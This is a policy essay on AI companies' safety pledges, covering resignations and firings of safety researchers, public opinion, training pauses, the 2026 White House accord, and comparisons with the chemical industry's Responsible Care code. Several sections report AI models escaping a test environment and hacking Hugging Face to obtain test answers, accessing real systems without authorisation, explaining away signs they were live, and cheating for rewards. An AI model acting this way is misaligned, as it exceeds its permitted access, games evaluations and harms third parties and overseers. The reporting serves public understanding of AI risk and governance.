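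### Resignations

Resignations have a poor record of changing what a company does. In the few months up to May 2024, eight OpenAI employees known for their concern about safety left, two of them dismissed for alleged leaks. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team meant to receive a fifth of the company's computing power, complained publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products". OpenAI responded by closing the team and spreading its members across other research groups. People who leave in protest can no longer argue or vote inside the company, which may make it easier for the company to carry on as before.

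OpenAI did release most former employees that month from their promises not to disparage it, and Altman apologised, after Vox reported on the terms the company set for departing staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the eight, had given up shares to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI. The demand was precise, journalists had the documents, and the company gave up little by agreeing to it.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September 2026. In a thread, he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly." The thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Employees who resigned earlier had given similar warnings, but this time senior employees who were staying supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work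 on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

That Saturday, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Given the timing, Coxon's resignation may have brought the announcement forward, and it certainly gave it a larger audience, but the promise itself seems to have had other causes. Amodei gave two reasons: the speed at which AI was now helping to build better AI, and the Hugging Face attack. Many safety researchers had been asking for this kind of access since August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the attack. A company would also struggle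 to work out such an arrangement in a few days.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Altman made the matching promise the same day, writing "we will do the same" in a post quoted by Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to the letter the three later sent to OpenAI's safety leadership.

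All three dispute the company's reasons for firing them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the true reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported her explanation that she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

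OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. Its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed in full, mentions a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" but doesn't describe it. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* noted that OpenAI was not more specific.

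Outsiders can't settle the dispute over the dismissals without seeing the evidence, which a company may have legal reasons to keep private. The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. In their letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers warned that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". If staff can't tell which contacts with outside evaluators are allowed, the cautious ones will avoid them all, and embedded evaluators will learn less from the people who know most.

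The letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed. In a second post on thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it was sincere. He thinks a better test is whether OpenAI meets a further request to spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would limit what the company could later punish.

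### Public opinion

Most Americans are uneasy about AI and want rules for it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that chose its own questions, 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or never be built. By October 2026, a Scripps News headline reported an AP-NORC poll in which most Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

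People can hold such views without caring much about them. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, hardly any mentioned AI. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes a surge in attention in September 2026 first to Coxon and then to calls for a slowdown by the heads of AI companies. Some of the public concern that month therefore resulted from the companies' statements and can't have caused them.

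The public has little direct influence over developers. According to another Scripps News headline, most Americans use AI but few are willing to pay for it, and a company loses little revenue when someone stops using a free product. Users moved Anthropic's app up the charts after the company's quarrel with the Defense Department, but they were rewarding a refusal it had already made.

Public pressure is more likely to change developers' promises when it works through politicians. In August 2026 the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the employees' petition and called for mandatory rules, in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. Within days of Coxon's resignation, the Republican senator Ted Cruz described AI as a "catastrophic risk" on a daytime talk show, and Bernie Sanders, on the left of the Senate, cited a poll in support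 of a pause. Representative Ted Lieu used the thread to argue for his own bill. Before the end of the month, the heads of six companies had signed the White House accord, which promised an external auditor. Public alarm may have helped produce the accord, but that alarm reached the companies through officials who could also threaten them with laws.

### Words and costly action

Sceptics object that this kind of pressure produces statements more readily than changes in behaviour that require sacrifice, and most of these cases support that view. Campaigners obtained documents and the names of some testers, and the employees' petition obtained two endorsements. Developers rejected or ignored calls to stop training, which demanded the greatest sacrifice, until they had a worrying incident of their own.

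Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons is the clearest exception. Thousands of employees had protested against a military contract. Google let the contract lapse, and the promise kept the company out of a lucrative market for some years. The employees were numerous and hard to replace, and their demand was specific enough that everyone could see whether Google had met it.

Embedded evaluators are a partial exception. Companies take a risk by admitting them, since they may publish embarrassing findings. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their departure as an excuse to back out, but in November it announced agreements with METR and three other assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The White House accord and rivalry with Anthropic also pushed OpenAI to do this, so the researchers' letter was not the only reason. But once OpenAI had publicly agreed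 with the letter, dropping METR would have looked like proof that the researchers were right.

A statement that takes little effort can therefore make a later retreat harder, if it is definite enough for somebody to notice the retreat. Altman's "we will do the same" was that definite, but OpenAI's endorsement of pacing "at some point in the future" was so vague that nobody could accuse the company of breaking it when it began training a stronger model a month later.

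## Does fear of harm produce pledges?

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, a month after it disclosed that its models had attacked another company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly warned three years earlier that AI might wipe out humanity, but OpenAI had kept training stronger models. So fear of harm doesn't reliably lead to restraint. One reason is that the people who run AI companies also have fears that push them to go faster.

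### Three fears

A developer may fear harm to the world, for instance from an AI that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon. It may fear harm to itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or a scandal. Or it may fear that slowing down will let a less careful rival get ahead.

In the earlier illustration, a safeguard cost a developer 10 and was worth 4 to it. A developer that fears more for the world values the safeguard at more than 4, though most of the benefit still goes to other people. Fear for the company adds a benefit that the developer keeps. Suppose a scandal would cost the developer 70, and the safeguard makes one ten percentage points less likely. That saves the developer 7 on average and raises the safeguard's value from 4 to 11, so the developer will pay for it even if nobody else does. But if adding the safeguard causes a delay in which a rival takes business worth 5,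 the cost rises to 15 and the developer no longer pays.

Fear of harm to the world or to the company encourages developers to show restraint, while fear of a rival discourages it. Fear of scandal may not lead to restraint, because a company can also avoid scandal by keeping quiet about problems or not looking for them. Concern for the world can strengthen fear of a rival, because a developer that expects its competitors to cause a disaster may race to stay ahead of them and regard this as a safety measure.

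In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei warned of an imminent "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). He also argued that slowing the technology substantially was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. A month later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its safeguards were not ready.

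### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. It placed no obligation on the signatories, and the Los Angeles Times asked in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Marketing can't be the whole explanation, since prominent academics who weren't selling a chatbot, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also signed, but their signatures don't show that the executives were equally worried.

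The White House promises followed less than two months later. Fear of extinction does not seem to have determined their content. Some, such as the tests for help with biological and cyber attacks, addressed the worst dangers, but others covered watermarks and cancer research, and none specified when a company must stop. Meta and Amazon made all eight promises although their chief executives had not signed the extinction statement, so a leader's fear seems to have made little difference to what a company promised.

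Two other promises from 2023 are more consistent with fear of harm. OpenAI's promise of computing power for research on controlling superhuman AI was expensive, hard for outsiders to check, and aimed at the danger its chief executive had just described. Anthropic's promise to pause addressed the same danger. OpenAI did not deliver the computing power, and Anthropic dropped its promise without ever halting a major training run under it. Forkast described OpenAI's pause in August 2026 as the first time a frontier developer had stopped its largest training effort over safety.

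### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. One of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Hugging Face had reported an intrusion by an AI agent the week before, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its part secret for long. By 24 July, other AI executives were demanding a fuller account (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). In the following week, OpenAI published two updates and announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. Fear of scandal probably contributed to this openness.

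OpenAI also restricted its own work. It reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that immediately after the incident it stopped frontier models from running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, on its research computers. Most companies would do something similar after a break-in. On 7 August OpenAI went further and slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework.

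On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If it had been worried only about another break-in, it could have repaired its test environment and carried on.

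### Anthropic's partial pause

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Even so, on 14 August Anthropic maintained that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its stated safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

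Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes a pause in reinforcement learning in "higher-risk" environments (the tasks and simulated settings in which models practise). Most of this training had restarted by the time Anthropic wrote about it. On 2 September, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the pause more broadly, reporting that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks.

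Going by these dates, the partial pause was probably under way on 14 August, when Anthropic was telling the public that its most capable models didn't need one. A company mainly interested in credit for caution would have mentioned it. Anthropic also describes an earlier slowdown. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month, because faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could check them, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work. If it didn't expect to publicise this, it can't have acted out of concern for its reputation. But it did have a commercial reason, since broken training tasks also make products worse.

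Anthropic acknowledged that the July incidents involved a mistake in an outside company's test environment, which had left internet access open. It could have put all the blame there, but it also described two faults in its models. They seemed to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

To find out where such behaviour comes from, Anthropic trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less. Other developers train their models in similar ways, so the finding gave them reason to worry too. But companies can interpret similar incidents differently. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had got into the systems of three real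 companies during a test. According to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, Google did not consider this misalignment, because Gemini had stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's essay of 12 September called on developers to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown a group of AI agents working together towards a goal that nobody had given them. That attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

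His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

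Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch the company but doesn't slow it down. It made slowing down depend on other companies and governments, as we would expect if it feared its rivals. In June, before the attack, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* had reported the company's view that without coordination a slowdown might let the "least cautious" developers catch up. The incident seems to have increased Anthropic's fear of its models without much reducing its fear of its competitors. Even so, it later delayed the start of its next training run without waiting for its rivals, as described earlier.

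Three rivals replied within hours. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. The next day he added that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start work on shared standards, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reported that Hassabis called the essay "the right path forward" and linked it to Google DeepMind's proposal for an industry standards body, but he left the details open.

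Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, wrote "Dario is right." According to Outlook India, he later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing and involved a model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

### Did the incidents cause the promises?

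The timing of the pauses fits this explanation well. OpenAI's first restrictions came before its employees petitioned for pacing, and well before the resignation at Anthropic that alarmed the public in September. By early September, only OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed pauses in training, and both had caused incidents.

Some people in the industry credited staff with the pauses. Nolan quotes the AI commentator known as Roon asking whether the pauses were a success for the petition. Axios reports that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and that Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, expected more researchers to leave if the company did not pause. Staff pressure is a plausible explanation and is compatible with the incident being one too, since staff had more reason to leave and to sign petitions once their employer's models had attacked somebody.

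The approaching share offerings explain the change in August less well. Both companies were already preparing to sell shares in June, when Anthropic wanted only the option of a coordinated pause and OpenAI argued that governments should decide the pace. But a scandal costs a company more when it is about to sell shares, so the offerings may have increased the fear of one.

Sam Altman cited safety when he ruled out an OpenAI IPO in 2026, and called a 10% chance of killing everyone by the end of the decade "unacceptable", according to Mint's *OpenAI's Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026). But OpenAI had been considering delaying the IPO until 2027 since at least June, before the attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (2026).

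Commercial interest better explains Amodei's essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A general slowdown would help the leader stay ahead. The August pauses are harder to explain by commercial interest, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time that rivals could use.

The threat of regulation was probably minor that August. Members of Congress had introduced a bill in July that would require developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, but the president opposed new limits and no federal law was close to passing. Lawmakers were more active by the time of the essay, and TheWrap mentions a September bill that would ban superintelligence. So the incidents were probably the main cause of the pauses, while the essay and the replies to it had several causes.

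### The sceptics

When asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, President Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) also quotes him asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that by "hoax" the president meant the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

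Trump's question about bankruptcy is fair. If the rules would ruin the companies, asking for them is strong evidence that their executives fear harm. But the executives may expect to do well under the rules they propose, as DuPont did when it backed limits on CFCs.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia told CBS that "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else". He put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Weeks earlier he had said that developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two positions are compatible if each company judges its own risk and no one else has to slow down. Huang also said that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready or deliver anything unsafe, and that nobody was asking it to. That is reasonable for products, but the July attack happened before there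 was a product to ship. Nvidia also has money at stake, since its sales depend on how fast developers build. On the Monday after Amodei's essay, share prices slipped at the prospect of a slower build-out.

Other critics agree that the technology is dangerous but distrust the companies. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future argued that people should take executives seriously when they call their technology dangerous, and should demand strict regulation because the industry can't be trusted to regulate itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A company that pauses voluntarily out of fear can resume as soon as its leaders are less worried.

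### Why the same fear had not worked before

The weakest point in the case that fear produces pledges is that the developers' leaders had been afraid, or had said so, for years. Altman and Amodei warned of extinction in 2023 and kept training models. Amodei explains that the models of that time were too weak to be worth pausing for. That is reasonable for 2023 but fits January 2026 less well, when he thought the danger was imminent and still considered a substantial slowdown untenable. He can reply that progress sped up only in the summer of 2026.

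The July attack changed the executives' estimate of the danger, and it also created an immediate problem for particular companies, with victims, investigators and reporters. Fear for the company and fear for the world were now both reasons for caution. Because the attack was public, each developer knew that its rivals had seen the same evidence and might also be slowing down, so it worried less about being overtaken. In the race models described earlier, there is a range of risk in which each side wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Unlike a private worry, a public shock can change both sides' expectations at once.

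Earlier industries also made promises after shocks. The Montreal Protocol came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, and American chemical companies launched Responsible Care four years after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. The ozone hole mainly made people fear for the world, while Bhopal made other chemical companies fear for their own businesses. AI developers reacted much faster, within weeks, but most of what they gave up at first was only weeks of time.

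The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so the case for restraint depends on predicting what a more capable model would do. A sceptic can accept the facts of the incident and still reject that prediction, as DuPont rejected a full phase-out of CFCs until more evidence arrived in 1988. Scientists independent of the CFC producers could measure the ozone layer every spring, but most of the evidence about AI incidents comes from the developers, and a developer that fears a scandal has a reason to publish less of it. In mid-September OpenAI introduced a formal framework for disclosing cases of misalignment, which could supply some of the missing evidence if the company follows it even when a disclosure would damage its reputation.

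## Do companies make pledges to head off regulation?

DuPont eventually wanted a binding treaty on CFCs, because limits on the old chemicals would create a market for its new ones. Most companies expect to lose from a new law, and a pledge may be a cheap way to avoid one. Legislators and campaigners who believe that an industry is already dealing with a problem have less reason to spend years forcing it to. Economists call this *pre-empting* regulation. (American lawyers use the same word for a federal law that overrides state laws.)

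### Making a campaign not worth its cost

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). They started from the fact that getting a law passed is expensive. People harmed by pollution have to find one another, raise money and lobby, while the industry lobbies against them. In the model, events happen in this order:

1. Firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
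2. The public sees the cuts and decides whether to organise.
3. If the public organises, both sides lobby and the government sets a compulsory standard. Otherwise the voluntary cuts stand.

Firms anticipate a campaign for regulation. Each voluntary cut reduces what the campaign could still win, so firms cut just enough that pushing for more isn't worth the effort.

Suppose a law would force an industry to cut 10 tonnes of pollution, each worth 10 to the public, and a successful campaign would cost the public 60. If the firms do nothing, the public campaigns, gains 100 and ends up 40 ahead. If the firms have already cut v tonnes, the law would add only 100 − 10v, and campaigning stops being worthwhile when

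100 − 10v ≤ 60

so v must be at least 4. If the first tonne costs the industry 1 to cut, the second 2 and so on, four tonnes cost it 10, while the law would have cost it 55. The industry saves 45, plus whatever it would have spent on lobbying.

If a campaign cost only 20, the industry would have to cut 8 tonnes, at a cost of 36. If it cost more than 100, the industry would do nothing, because nobody would campaign anyway. The model therefore predicts more voluntary restraint where people can organise easily. Maxwell and his co-authors tested this on releases of toxic chemicals in American states, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases more in states where membership was higher. That supports the model, but members of conservation groups can also embarrass a company directly, so the result doesn't cleanly separate fear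 of a law from concern for reputation.

In the example, the public ends up 40 ahead either way. Self-regulation gives it a four-tonne cut in pollution for free, while the law would give it a ten-tonne cut after it spent 60 on lobbying. The industry is better off with self-regulation, and neither side spends money on lobbying. Maxwell and his co-authors give conditions under which self-regulation makes some people better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are counted. These conditions can hold even when the air is dirtier than it would have been under the law.

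The public can lose if the model's conditions change. Firms in the model make their cuts before the public decides whether to campaign, but a pledge comes before the restraint it promises. If the industry promises four tonnes of cuts and delivers one, a public that gave up its campaign gets 10 instead of 40. A pledge may also make campaigning harder, for instance because sympathetic politicians lose interest. If that raises the cost of a campaign from 60 to 90, a one-tonne cut is enough to prevent one. People who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign, such as those living abroad, lose six tonnes of cuts and save nothing. AI pledges carry all three risks, since outsiders can't easily see whether developers keep them and an accident could hurt people in countries that had no say.

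### Bhopal and the chemical industry's code

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Two years later, the US Congress passed a law that made American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals each year. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. Except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

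The companies responded through their trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose original purpose was to protect its members from harmful regulation. In October 1989 it made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. It required members to keep reducing their waste but did not specify how much pollution they had to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could arguably meet the waste requirement by using less office paper.

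Members assessed their own progress every year, and each chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but said it had never done so. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was part of the reason for this leniency, since it often limits how far rival companies may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

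The code became stricter slowly. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the association at first set no deadline and saw only the combined results for all its members. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to put the whole code into practice, and it began telling a committee of its board which companies were behind. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the association decided to rank its 191 members on parts of the code, but it shared the ranking only with them.

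Nash also looked at which industries write such codes. Of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, only about seven had an environmental code. Most represented industries that the public considered dangerous or unable to control themselves, such as chemicals, oil and forestry. Drug companies make chemicals too, and their products also harm people, but the public trusted them more and they saw no need for a code. Nash concludes that the chemical, oil and forestry companies used their codes to defend themselves against regulation. But textile manufacturers adopted theirs to please customers such as The Gap, which had their own codes of conduct.

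### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the reports that Congress required after Bhopal to compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

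This comparison has a *selection problem* because companies chose whether to join. If companies with old, dirty plants joined because they needed the good name, members would improve slowly even if the code helped them. If companies joined because they were already planning to cut pollution, the code would look more effective than it was. King and Lenox tried to address this by comparing each company with itself over time, and the difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But that method can estimate the code's effect only from companies that joined or left during the study, and few did.

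In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join Responsible Care but would not directly change pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less because it has already done some of the required work. If Dow joins for that reason, its Louisiana plant also comes under the program, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Another such factor was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

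In an early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants, members' toxic air pollution per employee was about a fifth higher than non-members' in a simple comparison. After the correction for who joined, the gap shrank to about 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9%, while pollution from the average plant was falling by about 4% a year.

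Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did not design their study to find out why a code against pollution might have increased it, but they suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that companies treated membership as a substitute for cutting pollution. Either would be a small version of pre-emption. The estimate could also make members look worse than they were, if the code drew campaigners' attention to companies that had stayed out and those companies cut their pollution in response. This would fit King and Lenox's finding that non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not.

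Members did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction. This makes sense if members mainly wanted to avoid another Bhopal, since an explosion is more likely than a slow solvent leak to make the news and lead to a law.

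The chemical industry got what it wanted from its Responsible Care code. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King examined how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other chemical companies. Accidents hurt those share prices more after Bhopal, then less once Responsible Care began. Investors apparently came to think that one company's accident was less likely to bring new costs for the rest. It is harder to establish whether the code prevented any laws, because nobody knows which bills legislators would have written without it. It did not stop Congress from imposing strict new limits on toxic air pollution in 1990, a year after the code appeared.

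### What outside certification changed

Critics blamed the lack of outside checks. In 2002, after Lenox's research had attracted attention, the vice president of Responsible Care told Duke University's student newspaper that the association was changing the programme. He described a new management system and a compulsory security programme with "third-party verification" (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005, every member had to have an outsider certify that it was following the code.

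Certification had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions with those of other companies at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible difference due to the certification rule. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents.

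One likely reason is what the outsiders certified. Nash describes an optional check that the association introduced in the 1990s. Visitors confirmed that a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but did not judge whether the plan would work. If the later certificates also mostly covered management systems, a company could earn one without reducing its emissions.

### The law in prospect in 2023

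When seven companies made their pledge to the White House in July 2023, Congress was not close to passing a law on frontier AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had announced an outline for legislation in June, but he planned months of meetings with experts before any bill. The European Union was further ahead. Its parliament had just voted for an AI Act that imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models. In the United States, the most immediate threat of regulation was an executive order, which the White House mentioned when it announced the pledge.

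President Biden signed that order in October. It required developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government, so the July pledge did not prevent binding rules, which came within four months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The pre-emption model predicts that a weak threat of regulation will produce a small concession, and most of the eight promises required little new work from companies that already tested their models. But a company interested only in good publicity would also have chosen easy promises, so how easy they were doesn't reveal the motive. The expiry clause slightly favours a more generous reading, although the companies gave up nothing by agreeing to it. Under the clause, the pledge would last until regulations on the same subjects arrived, which presents it as a stopgap rather than a replacement for law.

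A company's general statements about regulation are a poor guide to which rules it will support, because it can sincerely want some regulation and still oppose most of the rules proposed. In May 2023, for example, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. In June, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as its own as "high risk", a category that carries much heavier duties.

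### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

The pressure for a law was greater in September 2026. In the weeks after an Anthropic researcher resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown, OpenAI kept disclosing new incidents. It acknowledged first that its agents had tried to reach an Australian government website, then that they had accessed the websites of three US federal agencies. On 28 September it cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model, which had failed internal safety tests, according to Axadle's *Trump promotes AI industry self-regulation at lunch with technology executives*.

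Voters were worried too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026) reports these figures and adds that local anger about data centres threatened Republicans in the elections on 3 November. The companies were already preparing some self-regulation. Four days before the meeting, Business Today's *Trump to sit down with tech CEOs on AI* (2026) noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned a joint safety group called SAFA for early 2027.

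On the morning of the 29th, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. He then had lunch with the executives and signed a document with six of them. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. The other three were chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, were also at the White House that day, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* does not list them as signatories. Microsoft and Amazon had both made the 2023 pledge.

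The text, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", takes up about a page. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should then set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
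2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing. The text leaves open who may serve as one.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the passage on legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signatories add that they are committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them.

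Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* explains that a company that breaks the accord may face political pressure and lose its reputation or some investors, but the government gains no new power to fine it or block a model. Trump added that the companies were subject to regulation by the Justice Department and the FBI anyway, and that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

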